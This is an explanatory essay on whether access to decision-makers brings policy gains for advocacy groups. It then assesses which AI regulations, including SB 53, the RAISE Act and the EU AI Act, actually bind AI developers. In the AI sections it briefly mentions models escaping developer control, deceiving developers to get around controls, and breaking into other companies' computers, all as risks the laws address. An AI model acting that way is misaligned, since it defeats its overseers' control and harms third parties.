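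The usual difficulty is that part of the chain is missing. If the chair and the head of the committee settled the hours over the telephone, the minutes won't record it, and a strict researcher may conclude that she had no influence. Interviews can fill the gap, but lobbyists and officials both have reasons to misrepresent what happened. Dür's best-known example is Maria Green Cowles's study of the European Round Table of Industrialists, a group of business leaders, and the Single European Act of the 1980s. Cowles pointed to the group's access to decision-makers, the reappearance of its ideas in their decisions, and the timing. All three are consistent with influence, but they would also appear if governments already wanted a single market and welcomed business leaders who agreed with them. Process tracing also takes so much work that a researcher can do it for only a few cases, which tend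 to be the most contentious.

Surveys of attributed influence are much easier. Researchers ask groups how influential they are, or ask their peers or outside experts. The answers can cover every channel at once, including private telephone calls. But they measure reputation, and people have reasons to misreport it. Dür describes how, in European trade policy, non-governmental organizations complain that business has all the influence, while business lobbyists complain about the power of non-governmental organizations. The method is especially risky for studying seats, because a place on a committee helps make a group look influential.

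Baumgartner and colleagues checked one such reputation. *Fortune* magazine used to publish a list of the 25 most powerful lobbying organizations in Washington, based on a survey of legislators, their staff, White House aides and lobbyists. The number of these organizations on a side had essentially no correlation with that side's success (−0.03 after two years and −0.02 after four), so it did not help predict who would win. This is partly because powerful groups often faced each other, as they did on 17 issues.

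Researchers measure preference attainment by comparing what a group wanted with what it got, so they do not need to rely on opinions. If the residents wanted no night burning and the furnaces now burn for four hours a night instead of eight, the residents are halfway to their goal. Researchers can apply this method to hundreds of groups. Baumgartner and colleagues used a simple version, scoring each side 2 for full success, 1 for partial success and 0 for none.

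A group can get what it wants by luck. A neighborhood association that had always favored four hours, and never told anyone, would get a perfect score. *Structural lobbying power?* (2026) examines this possibility with a survey of interest group leaders in eight European polities, including leaders of organizations that do little or no lobbying. The score can also miss influence when a group's efforts only cancel out someone else's. If the operator presses for twelve hours and the chair holds the council to eight, she has been influential but scores zero.

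Dür recommends combining methods. To study seats, a researcher could simply score preference attainment for every group, seated or not, and then trace the process in a few cases chosen by a fixed rule. The most useful cases would be seated groups that won something the antagonist had strongly opposed, because the antagonist was least likely to have granted those demands without the seat.

### A comparison with invented numbers

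Suppose a researcher has coded 200 groups, each working on a different issue, and half of them hold seats. Within five years, 51 of the 100 seated groups have won a gain, compared with 18 of the 100 unseated ones. The seat appears to raise a group's chance of winning a gain by 33 percentage points.

The researcher then sorts the groups by what they asked for at the start. Most of the seated groups had moderate demands, and most of the others had far-reaching ones.

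| Demand | Seated groups that gained | Unseated groups that gained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 48 of 80 (60%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 10 points |
| Far-reaching | 3 of 20 (15%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 5 points |
| All groups, unadjusted | 51 of 100 (51%) | 18 of 100 (18%) | 33 points |
| All groups, adjusted | 37.5% | 30% | 7.5 points |

To adjust for selection, the researcher calculates what each success rate would be if seated and unseated groups had the same mix of demands. Half of the 200 groups had moderate demands, so the adjusted rate is 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 15, or 37.5 percent, for seated groups and 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 10, or 30 percent, for unseated groups. The adjusted gap is 7.5 percentage points, which means that more than three-quarters of the apparent benefit came from differences in the groups' demands.

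The remaining 7.5 points are uncertain. Only 20 moderate groups lacked a seat and only 20 far-reaching groups had one, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of about 7 points to a gain of about 22. The adjustment also accounts only for differences that the researcher recorded. If the seated groups more often faced officials who already agreed with them, that could explain some or all of the 7.5 points.

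The estimate also depends on the rule about original demands. Suppose 20 of the 80 seated groups in the moderate row had started with far-reaching demands, softened them on the committee, and won the softened version in 12 cases. Judged by what they first asked for, none of the 20 gained anything. Once the researcher moves them to the far-reaching row, 36 of the remaining 60 moderate seated groups have gained, still 60 percent. But only 3 of 40 far-reaching seated groups have gained, or 7.5 percent, compared with 10 percent of far-reaching groups without seats. With 80 moderate and 120 far-reaching groups overall, the adjusted benefit of a seat falls from 7.5 points to 2.5, and the seat now appears to slightly harm groups with far-reaching demands.

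## Does a seat at the table lead to policy gains later?

Research on whether a seat at the table leads to policy gains covers far fewer cases than the 200 invented groups, and its findings conflict. In some studies, groups that gained a role in decision-making won more than groups that pressed from outside, while in others, groups attended meetings for years and changed almost nothing. The settings differ so much that both findings may be right.

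### Two American campaigns

In 1993, Thomas Rochon and Daniel Mazmanian argued that entering the policy process is the most effective way for a movement to change policy. They distinguished this from winning a particular policy and from changing social values. They reasoned that authorities are often more willing to include a group than to accept its demands, so a group can gain inclusion first and use it to work towards winning those demands.

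Their evidence came from two American movements. The nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s pressed directly for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, and failed. The movement to control hazardous waste gained a part in regulatory decisions and in how officials carried them out, and was influencing policy through both.

But access was not the only difference between the two movements. A freeze needed the agreement of a hostile government and was close to a single decision that campaigners would either win or lose. Waste policy involves many smaller decisions about which sites to clean, how thoroughly, and who may dump what, so a group can lose most of them and still win several. Freeze campaigners might have failed even with seats on an arms control panel, and waste campaigners might have won something without any seats. The comparison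 better supports a narrower claim, that participation helps when authorities make many separate decisions over a long period.

Böhm (2015), in *The Social Structure of Political Influence*, a dissertation on how outsiders get access to political elites, summarizes David Meyer's research on the part of the freeze campaign that tried to work through institutions. These activists adopted more moderate goals and turned from the general public to Congress. Most of the movement saw this as a retreat and kept its distance, and the activists had too few resources left to achieve even the moderate goals. Lobbying Congress differs from holding a seat, but a group that accepts a seat could lose its supporters in the same way.

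### Activists in German parliaments

Böhm's own study of Germany has more cases. The German antinuclear movement wanted to close every reactor in the country. After the Green Party was founded in 1980, some of the movement's activists joined it and won seats in state and national parliaments. Böhm collected the names of 352 Green members who served up to 2002. He searched biographies, party archives and parliamentary questions for signs that they had campaigned against nuclear power before entering parliament. He could classify 328 of them, of whom 57 had been activists.

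Böhm then calculated, for each month in each of seven states, what share of the Green members were former activists. He counted a success whenever a commercial reactor closed or a company gave up plans to build one, which happened 15 times between 1972 and 2002. He studied these successes with event history analysis, which estimates the chance that an event will happen in the next month if it has not happened yet.

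Successes came faster as the share of former activists rose to roughly 30 to 40 percent, and more slowly as it rose further. Böhm had predicted this pattern. He expected activists to support each other inside the party, but the movement to become suspicious if it grew too close to the political system. The number of demonstrators and the amount of press coverage had no statistically significant effect. Neither did the budget of Greenpeace Germany, which Böhm used as a rough measure of lobbying.

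The Greens never held more than about 12 percent of the seats in these parliaments, so the activists can't have worked mainly by outvoting anyone. Böhm suggests that they passed information to the movement. A member of a state parliament could formally ask whether the government was holding informal talks about a new nuclear plant. If it was, the movement could start protesting before the company had applied for a permit. Members could also find out from officials how best to delay a project. On this account, the seat was valuable largely because people outside parliament were ready to act on the information.

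The estimated effect is too large to take literally. According to Böhm's two main coefficients, raising the share of activists from zero to 20 percent would multiply the monthly chance of success by about 23. The model estimates the effects of seven variables from 15 successes, or about two per variable, when a common rule of thumb is at least ten. It is also odd that the activists' share had a significant effect but their number in parliament did not. One activist among three Green members counts as 33 percent, and it is hard to see why she would achieve more than five activists among thirty.

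The direction of the effect is more believable, but it could have another explanation. A state with a strong antinuclear movement may elect more activists and also be a harder place to run a reactor. The counts of demonstrators only partly adjust for this, since a movement can be strong in years when it holds few marches.

Böhm classified members by what they had done before they were elected, so some may no longer have belonged to the movement in the way Gamson's definition of inclusion requires. Petra Kelly, for example, one of the most important Green politicians, came from the antinuclear movement. Soon after she entered parliament, local activists accused her of neglecting their cause for more prestigious international work.

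People who get in can also stop sharing the interests of those they left outside. In another chapter of the dissertation, Böhm and Henning Hillmann examine slave traders in eighteenth-century Bristol. Most could not join the Society of Merchant Venturers, the elite body with close ties to the city's government. The few who did join soon gave up the slave trade for safer business. When the campaign for abolition began in 1787, the traders' best-connected former partners had little reason to defend them. A challenger whose leaders move into comfortable official posts could lose its advocates in a similar way, though the slave traders were not a protest group.

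### Access to European trade policy

European trade policy provides the best-known evidence that a group can have access for years and gain little from it. The European Commission negotiates trade agreements for the European Union. After the World Trade Organization (WTO) began work in 1995, non-governmental organizations (NGOs) working on development, human rights and the environment demanded a say in these negotiations, and the Commission responded by opening its procedures. The MZES project *State-Society Relations in European Trade Policy*, at the University of Mannheim, examined one of the main channels, the Civil Society Dialogue, in which trade officials meet NGOs and business groups.

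Dür and de Bièvre (2007), in *Inclusion without Influence?*, asked whether this access had changed policy. They surveyed NGOs and business groups, and did case studies of the negotiation of Economic Partnership Agreements with African, Caribbean and Pacific countries and of the EU's policy on access to medicines in developing countries. They concluded that the NGOs had gained access to policymakers but had largely failed to shift outcomes in their favor. The case studies make this conclusion more convincing than the survey alone would.

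Dür and de Bièvre attribute the result to how little the NGOs could offer politicians or threaten them with. The costs and benefits that concern these NGOs are spread thinly over many people, few of whom will change their vote because of a clause in a trade agreement. A firm that employs 3,000 people in one district can make a politician worry about the next election, but an NGO that speaks for patients in southern Africa can't make a comparable threat in Europe.

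Hannah's *Embedded NGOs and the Doha Development Round* follows the medicines case in more detail, from 1998 to 2008. The WTO's intellectual property agreement, TRIPS, requires member countries to protect patents, including those on drugs. During the AIDS crisis, NGOs campaigned for public health to take priority over patent rights. By early 2001 they were discussing policy directly with EU officials, and that November the WTO's members adopted the Doha Declaration on TRIPS and public health. Many scholars and activists regard the campaign as proof that NGOs can influence international policy.

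Hannah is more skeptical, mostly because of what happened after the declaration, which had left open how countries without drug factories could obtain cheap medicines. As negotiators worked on this problem, the discussion became more technical and NGOs applied less pressure. EU policymakers then returned to the outcomes they had originally preferred. In Hannah's account, they had made small concessions in the least vital areas, or clarified existing rules, to keep the wider trade negotiations moving. A coder would probably have recorded a gain if they stopped at the end of 2001, but might have recorded very little if they continued to 2008.

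Dür and de Bièvre's coding may also have missed later gains for the NGOs, because their article was published before the EU concluded its partnership agreement with the Caribbean countries in 2008. The agreement included commitments on labor and environmental standards, which could count as a modest gain, although its text does not show who was responsible for them. It also set up a new consultative body for civil society. Rochon and Mazmanian would have expected this, since a government that resists a group's demands may still be willing to consult it.

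Other EU trade agreements have created similar bodies, called domestic advisory groups. ECDPM, a development policy think tank, reports limited evidence that these bodies have achieved anything substantial and says participants are increasingly disappointed. In a later article, *A glass quite empty*, de Bièvre extends the argument to the WTO and bilateral agreements. He finds that groups of this kind have had little or no influence on routine trade policy and warns against confusing inclusion with influence. His finding agrees with the 2007 study but is not fully independent of it, because one researcher worked on both.

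NGOs have won in European trade policy at least once. A paper presented at the ECPR, an association of political scientists, credits citizen groups with defeating the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, a treaty on enforcing intellectual property rights. The European Parliament rejected the treaty in 2012, after large street protests. This fits Dür and de Bièvre's explanation quite well, because members of the Parliament have to win elections and Commission officials do not. The protesters also only needed to stop a new treaty, whereas the campaigners for medicines wanted to change existing rules.

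Observers can easily confuse access with influence. Table.Media's *Lobby contacts* (2025) reported that NGOs had "gained more influence" under Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, but its analysis counted contacts, not policies. According to The Good Lobby's *Who gets access to the EU Commission?* (2026), the NGOs' share of meetings with commissioners' offices fell from 22 percent in von der Leyen's first term to 16 percent, while companies and trade associations accounted for 69 percent. The Good Lobby, an advocacy group, links the fall to the Commission's shift from its environmental program to economic competitiveness. If this is right, the NGOs had more access when the Commission already wanted some of what they wanted.

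### How access to one politician can backfire

Access can also make policy worse for a group, even if the politician who grants it is friendly and the group keeps all its supporters. Judd (2022), in *Access to Proposers and Influence in Collective Policymaking*, shows how this can happen in a mathematical model of a legislature.

In Judd's model, politicians bargain over a policy that varies along a line, such as the number of hours a furnace burns each night. In every round, a randomly chosen politician makes a proposal, and the median politician, the one in the middle, accepts or rejects it. Bargaining ends if she accepts; otherwise the existing policy stays in place and bargaining goes to another round. An interest group has access to one politician, the target. Access is the probability that the group can lobby the target when she is chosen to propose. If it can, it offers her something,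 such as help with drafting, in return for a different proposal, and the two settle on the policy halfway between the ones they each want.

The median politician knows about the group's access and takes it into account when she votes. She will accept any proposal within some distance *x* of her own ideal policy, where

*x*² = [(1 − *d*)*q*² + *dp*(*ay*² + (1 − *a*)*z*²)] / (1 − *de*).

Here *q*, *y* and *z* are also distances from her ideal. The existing policy is at distance *q*, and the target's proposal is at *y* if the group lobbies her and at *z* if it does not. The group's access is *a*, the chance that the target makes the proposal is *p*, and the chance that either of two extreme politicians makes it is *e*. The last term, *d*, measures the politicians' patience. The closer it is to 1, the more they care about the final settlement and the less about another round of the existing policy.

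Suppose, with invented numbers, that a night lasts twelve hours and the furnaces burn for ten of them. The median councilor wants six hours of burning, and the residents' group wants four. Of the two extreme councilors, one wants no burning and the other wants it all night. The group can get access to a councilor who wants five hours. She and the two extreme councilors each have a 30 percent chance of making the proposal, the median councilor has a 10 percent chance, and *d* is 0.9.

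Without access, *x*² is (1.6 + 0.27 × 1²) / 0.46, or about 4.07, so the median councilor accepts anything within 2.02 hours of her ideal. With full access, the friendly councilor will propose 4.5 hours instead of 5, which is farther from what the median councilor wants. That raises *x*² to (1.6 + 0.27 × 1.5²) / 0.46, or about 4.80, and she now accepts anything within 2.19 hours, because the next proposal is likely to be worse for her. This also helps the councilor who favors burning, who can now pass 8.2 hours instead of 8.0.

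The result changes if the group has access to a councilor who wants three hours, which is less than the group itself wants.

| | Target wants five hours | Target wants three hours |
|---|---|---|
| Target's proposal without access | 5.0 hours | 3.1 hours |
| Target's proposal with full access | 4.5 hours | 3.5 hours |
| What the median councilor accepts without access | 4.0 to 8.0 hours | 3.1 to 8.9 hours |
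| What the median councilor accepts with full access | 3.8 to 8.2 hours | 3.3 to 8.7 hours |
| Change in the group's expected loss | 5 percent higher | 11 percent lower |

The last row shows the group's loss, which the model defines as the squared distance between the outcome and the group's ideal, plus whatever the group gives the target. Both targets are an hour away from the group's position, but access to the more moderate one hurts the group. Access to the more radical one helps because the group moderates that target's proposals. The median councilor is then more willing to wait for a better offer, so she is stricter with both extremes.

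Judd proves a general version of this result. A fairly moderate group does best with access to politicians somewhat more extreme than itself, and it should avoid those who are slightly more centrist. Access also has no effect if the target would already propose the most that the median will accept, which is often the case when a radical group has a radical ally.

The model contains no data, and protest groups may not fit its assumptions well. It assumes that the median politician knows exactly how much access the group has, and that the group has something to trade. A residents' association might have only volunteers and research to offer. Still, the model shows a problem for empirical work. If access to one politician changes how others vote and what they propose, a researcher can't measure its effect by comparing politicians who were accessible to the group with those who weren't. Access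 may influence a decision even when the group never lobbies, because other politicians act on the possibility that it will.

### The conditions that recur

Across these studies, groups seem to gain more from access when they control something the antagonist needs, and votes are the clearest example. In the German state of Hesse in 1983, the Greens agreed to tolerate a minority government in exchange for a promise to leave nuclear power production as it was. The government depended on Green votes, and both sides understood that it made the promise to get them. The defeat of the anti-counterfeiting treaty and the NGOs' failures in routine trade policy also fit this pattern. This is reasonable evidence from several settings, but none of the studies compares otherwise similar groups with and without votes to offer. The evidence also concerns elected politicians more than committees of officials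 or company boards, which may need different things from a challenger.

A closely related condition is a credible threat to leave, since a group's votes give it little bargaining power if everyone knows it will never withdraw them. The Greens in Hesse withdrew their support in 1984 and again demanded the early closure of existing plants. In Taiwan, the antinuclear movement had only one possible ally, the Democratic Progressive Party. Böhm cites research by Ming-sho Ho in which activists ended up campaigning for the party because they had no alternative. The theory is persuasive, and Holdo makes a similar argument about movements that can withdraw their approval, but the evidence here is only a few case histories. The theory is also hard to test, because a threat that works may never have to be carried out.

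Other researchers put more weight on whether the demand suits the antagonist. John Dryzek and colleagues compared environmental movements in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Norway in *Green States and Social Movements* (2003). They argued that inclusion brings results when a movement can connect its aim to a core interest of the state, such as economic growth. A group that shows the council how shorter burning hours would save money has a better chance on the committee than one that asks the council to give up revenue. Hannah similarly argues that NGOs succeeded in the medicines case only when their demands conformed to the legal and free-market outlook that dominates trade policy.

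If a researcher decides that a demand fitted the state's interests only after the state has granted it, the reasoning is circular and the theory can't be proved wrong. To test the theory, someone has to rate the fit of each demand beforehand. The lobbying study by Baumgartner and colleagues comes closest, because they could observe the administration's position separately from the result. Its finding that advocates did much better when the administration was not defending existing policy is the strongest quantitative support for this condition, although it covers advocates in general and not only groups with seats. Fit may predict which seated groups gain something, but it may also make the seat itself less important.

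Where the seat is in the process probably matters too. The hazardous waste campaigners took part in decisions that officials made repeatedly, and the German activists could learn about a plant before anyone had applied to build it. In Judd's model, a group that wants access to a politician will pay more for it if she is more likely to make the proposal. Judd cites evidence that real interest groups behave this way, since members of important committees attract more campaign contributions. This shows what groups believe access is worth, which may differ from what they gain from it. A more recent formal model, in *Persuasive lobbying and the value of connections* (Awad and Minaudier, 2025), also starts from the problem that it is unclear what researchers can infer from lobbying spending.

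A direct test would compare groups with similar demands and similar outside support. Some would have seats on bodies where officials draft proposals, and others on bodies that only discuss finished ones. If the residents' chair could choose, she would do better to join the working group that writes the burning schedule than the committee that comments on it. She would also be wise to stay in touch with the marchers, because she may still need their support.

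## What counts as a binding constraint on an AI developer?

The residents can tell whether their campaign worked by reading the furnace log, but groups that campaign on AI safety have no comparable record. They want to prevent catastrophes, such as an AI model helping somebody build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control, and nearly everyone alive would benefit if they succeeded. A year without a catastrophe might mean that a rule worked, or that nothing was going to happen anyway. It is easier to observe whether AI developers have to behave differently.

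For AI policy, a binding constraint can therefore stand in for Gamson's new advantages. It is a requirement that a developer cannot drop at will, that someone else can enforce, and that rules out something the developer would otherwise do. The last condition matters because "binding" has both a legal and an economic sense. A speed limit of 200 kilometers an hour legally binds every driver, but it makes no difference to one whose car can't go faster than 150. A statute requiring what all developers already do would have as little effect.

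A binding constraint is an imperfect stand-in for gains, because a badly designed rule could bind developers without protecting anyone, and a developer might do something valuable without any rule. In Schumaker's terms, the test covers policy and output but not impact.

### Six questions about a rule

An observer can apply the definition by asking six questions about any rule.

- Who must obey it? It may cover every developer, only the largest, or a single company.
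- Who wrote its content? A legislature or regulator may set the standard, or the developer may write its own.
- Who can detect a breach? Outsiders may have a right to inspect, or they may depend on what the developer tells them.
- What is the penalty, and is it large compared with what the developer gains by breaking the rule?
- Who can repeal it, and how quickly?
- What does it stop the developer from doing?

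One bad answer can keep a constraint from binding, even if the other five are good. For example, if the council bans night burning and sets an enormous fine, but nobody can see the furnaces after dark, the ban depends on the operator's honesty.

### Promises, policies and company law

The instruments that might restrain a developer form a rough ladder.

| Instrument | Who can drop or repeal it | Who can enforce it | What it rules out |
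|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement | The developer, at once | Nobody, unless it misleads people | Nothing |
| Voluntary commitment | The developer, at some cost to its reputation | Critics and customers, by complaining | Whatever the developer promised not to do, while it keeps its word |
| Company safety policy | The developer's managers or board | The board | Releases that fail the company's own tests |
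| Corporate governance duty | Shareholders, by a vote | Some shareholders, in court | Ignoring the company's public purpose altogether |
| Disclosure law | The legislature | A public official, in court | Secrecy and false statements |
| Law that sets limits | The legislature | A regulator or court | Conduct beyond the limit |

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in September that President Trump and six AI companies had signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves". According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering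 whether to turn the accord into regulation. That could completely change the penalties for breaking it and how it can be repealed, even if the promises stay the same.

A company safety policy sets out which dangerous abilities the developer will test for and what it will do if a model has them. The developer writes the policy, can amend it, and judges the test results. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company has begun working with outside evaluators who have roughly the access of an employee. They may notice when the company departs from its policy, but they have no power to fine it or stop a release.

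Company law adds a weak constraint. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue over that balance, so a member of the public who thinks the directors have taken too much risk can't bring such a claim. Directors also have wide discretion. They can't ignore the public purpose, but the duty rules out few particular decisions.

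### Why a duty to follow one's own policy binds only in part

Suppose the council passes a bylaw requiring the incinerator's operator to publish a burning schedule, explain how it takes the neighbors' health into account, and keep to the schedule. The operator may set any hours and change them at any time, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The bylaw would stop the operator from burning in secret, but the operator could still burn all night if its schedule included those hours.

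California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, works much like this bylaw. It took effect on January 1, 2026. DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) predicted it would probably be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States. The law, reproduced in full in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, applies to frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

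Each of these large developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, commits serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

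SB 53 lists ten topics that a developer's framework must cover, including thresholds for dangerous abilities, safeguards, security and the use of outside assessors. The developer decides what to write under each. It could set a demanding or lax threshold, and say that it uses outside assessors occasionally. The act doesn't forbid training or releasing any kind of model. If a developer's framework permits a release despite a known catastrophic risk, the developer can publish a summary of the risk and release the model without breaching SB 53, though other laws still apply.

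A developer that finds its framework inconvenient can also amend it. The developer has 30 days to publish a material change and a justification, so the public may learn of a weaker rule after the developer has relied on it. A court might decide that the published version applies until a new one replaces it, but the act doesn't settle this.

The duty to comply also gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague. A developer that promises 200 hours of outside testing breaks the law if it does 150, but if it promises only "appropriate" testing, a breach is hard to prove.

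Even so, SB 53 binds developers in ways that a voluntary policy does not. A developer that could once have quietly abandoned its policy must now either follow it or change it publicly, and journalists, customers and its own staff can object to each change. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. With each new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and of how far outside evaluators were involved.

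How much this changed depends on what developers were doing before. According to the act's findings, the major developers had already made publishing such frameworks an industry best practice, though not all reported consistently or in enough detail. For a developer with a thorough published policy, the main new burden is that it can no longer ignore that policy. The change is larger for one that published little. Anthropic supported the bill, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, which is some evidence that it expected to comply easily.

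### Detection and penalties in California

The public sees only part of the evidence of a breach. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The act requires no outside audit.

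Incident reports are another source, but the definition of a reportable incident is narrow. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If a model broke into another company's computers and caused $10 million in damage but injured nobody, that would count as a critical safety incident only if the model had also deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

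Employees may therefore be the most likely to detect a breach. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing these risks if they report a violation to the attorney general or federal authorities. A court can order a company to stop retaliating against them. Other employees keep their ordinary whistleblower rights.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about 53 minutes. If releasing a model two weeks early is worth $20 million, and the chance of being fined is one in two, the expected fine for one violation is at most $500,000. At those odds, the fine would have to exceed $40 million to outweigh the gain. But the act does not explain how to count violations, and a persistent breach might count as several. A lawsuit would also do damage that this calculation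 leaves out.

In September, the California Department of Justice announced a subpoena to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). It was part of an investigation into incidents resulting from the company's operations and models, including one involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In November, the department announced a lawsuit alleging that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (*It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

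The suit is good evidence that California's attorney general is willing to take a large developer to court. It is evidence about SB 53 only to the extent that its claims rest on that act rather than older laws. By early December the suit was three weeks old, too recent to show what a court would make OpenAI do.

### New York's version and the federal threat to both

New York's RAISE Act will apply from January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would revise it, and signed the revisions on March 27, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the revisions as aligning the act with California's law.

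They also lowered the fines for breaking it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that both maximums fell by 90 percent, leaving $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for any later one. The threshold for a large developer is now $500 million in revenue, as in California. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* adds that the final act leaves out the outside audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts. The act keeps a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, much shorter than California's usual 15 days.

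New York may still end up with the stricter law, because the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules under it. Within the limits of the act, the department could specify what a safety framework must contain without waiting for the legislature, so developers would no longer decide all of the content themselves. The department has not yet written such rules.

Both laws are also vulnerable to federal action. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an executive order of December 11, 2025, that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome. An executive order cannot by itself repeal a state law, but Congress could override one by statute, and a court could strike one down. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts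 with a developer's contract with the federal government.

A developer that wanted to escape these laws would therefore do better to lobby Congress than to fight two state legislatures. Anthropic has publicly taken the opposite position. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas.

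### The European Union's duty to reduce risk

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, comes closer to setting a limit. It presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. Providers of models with systemic risk must test them, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The legal duty to mitigate applies regardless of the provider's own policy.

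| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act as amended | EU: AI Act, models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^26 operations; heaviest duties above $500 million in revenue | $500 million in revenue for large developers | 10^25 operations, as a presumption |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
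| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general and Department of Financial Services | European Commission |
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties August 2, 2025; fines August 2, 2026 |

For the developer with $10 billion in revenue, the largest European fine would be $300 million, or about 11 days' revenue. With a one-in-two chance of detection, the expected fine at that maximum would be $150 million, far more than the $20 million the developer would gain from an early release. Actual fines may well fall below the maximum. Under the act, the Commission can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine it for refusing. Neither SB 53 nor any voluntary policy contains a comparable power.

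Most of the detail on what counts as adequate mitigation comes from a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but the act binds providers whether or not they sign. A provider that signs can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until European standards replace it. One that does not sign must show in some other adequate way that it complies, which takes more explanation. The Commission takes commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

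Under the code's chapter on safety and security, signatories write their own safety framework and set their own criteria for which systemic risks are acceptable. Unlike California, the Commission can reject the result. If a company sets a lax criterion and follows it, SB 53 gives the attorney general little to challenge, but the Commission can argue that the company has failed to mitigate the risk, which the AI Act directly requires it to do.

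Whether it will do so is uncertain. By December 2026 it had held the power to fine for only four months, and developers have until August 2, 2027, to bring models that were on the market before August 2, 2025, into compliance. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to delay parts of the act mainly concerned separate rules for high-risk systems and did not change the starting dates for general-purpose models.

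Any compute threshold can miss a dangerous model. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* argues that computing power is a useful screen because officials can measure it and developers know it before training, but that it does not define risk. More efficient methods can produce the same abilities with less computing, and adjustments that take little computing can change what a model can do after training. SB 53 counts the computing used for later adjustments, but if the original training took 9 × 10^25 operations and the adjustments another 5 × 10^24, the total of 9.5 × 10^25 is still below the threshold, however dangerous the model's new abilities are.

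### An order under a voluntary system

The strictest constraint of 2026 in the United States did not come from any of these laws. On June 2, President Trump issued an executive order on advanced AI that called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to new models up to 30 days before release (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). The order expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing. Just Security points out that the president could not lawfully have created a licensing system without citing an existing statute or getting a new one from Congress.

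Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the order as a ban on foreigners using Fable. Anthropic had to withdraw the models from everyone, presumably because a service open to the public can't easily check every user's nationality. They returned on July 1, according to Conner.

For those 19 days, the order was a binding constraint by the definition used here, because Anthropic could not drop the requirement, the government could enforce it, and it stopped the company from selling its best products. It was a poor rule, though. It covered one company, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objects that it followed no formal testing process or agreed threshold. The trigger was apparently a report from Amazon that someone could get around a model's safeguards.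 Another developer could not have learned from the order how to avoid the same treatment, and the officials who imposed the controls could lift them just as freely.

*Transformer* also doubted whether safety was the motive, since the government was already in a dispute with Anthropic. Motive doesn't affect the coding, because new advantages count whatever caused them, but it does affect how long a constraint is likely to last. If officials restrict a model to punish its developer, they may lift the restriction when the dispute ends, even if the model is no safer.

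OpenAI's next release suggests that the order had effects beyond Anthropic. On June 26, the company limited access to its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners and said publicly that it did so at the government's request. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, treats this as proof that the framework is voluntary in name only.

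That reading is plausible, because a company that has just seen the government remove a rival's products has good reason to agree to a polite request. But OpenAI might have agreed anyway, to keep on good terms with a large customer or because it shared the government's concern, and we can't tell from the timing which motive it had. Calling a request "voluntary" doesn't settle whether it is binding, so an observer applying the six questions should look at what happens to a company that refuses.

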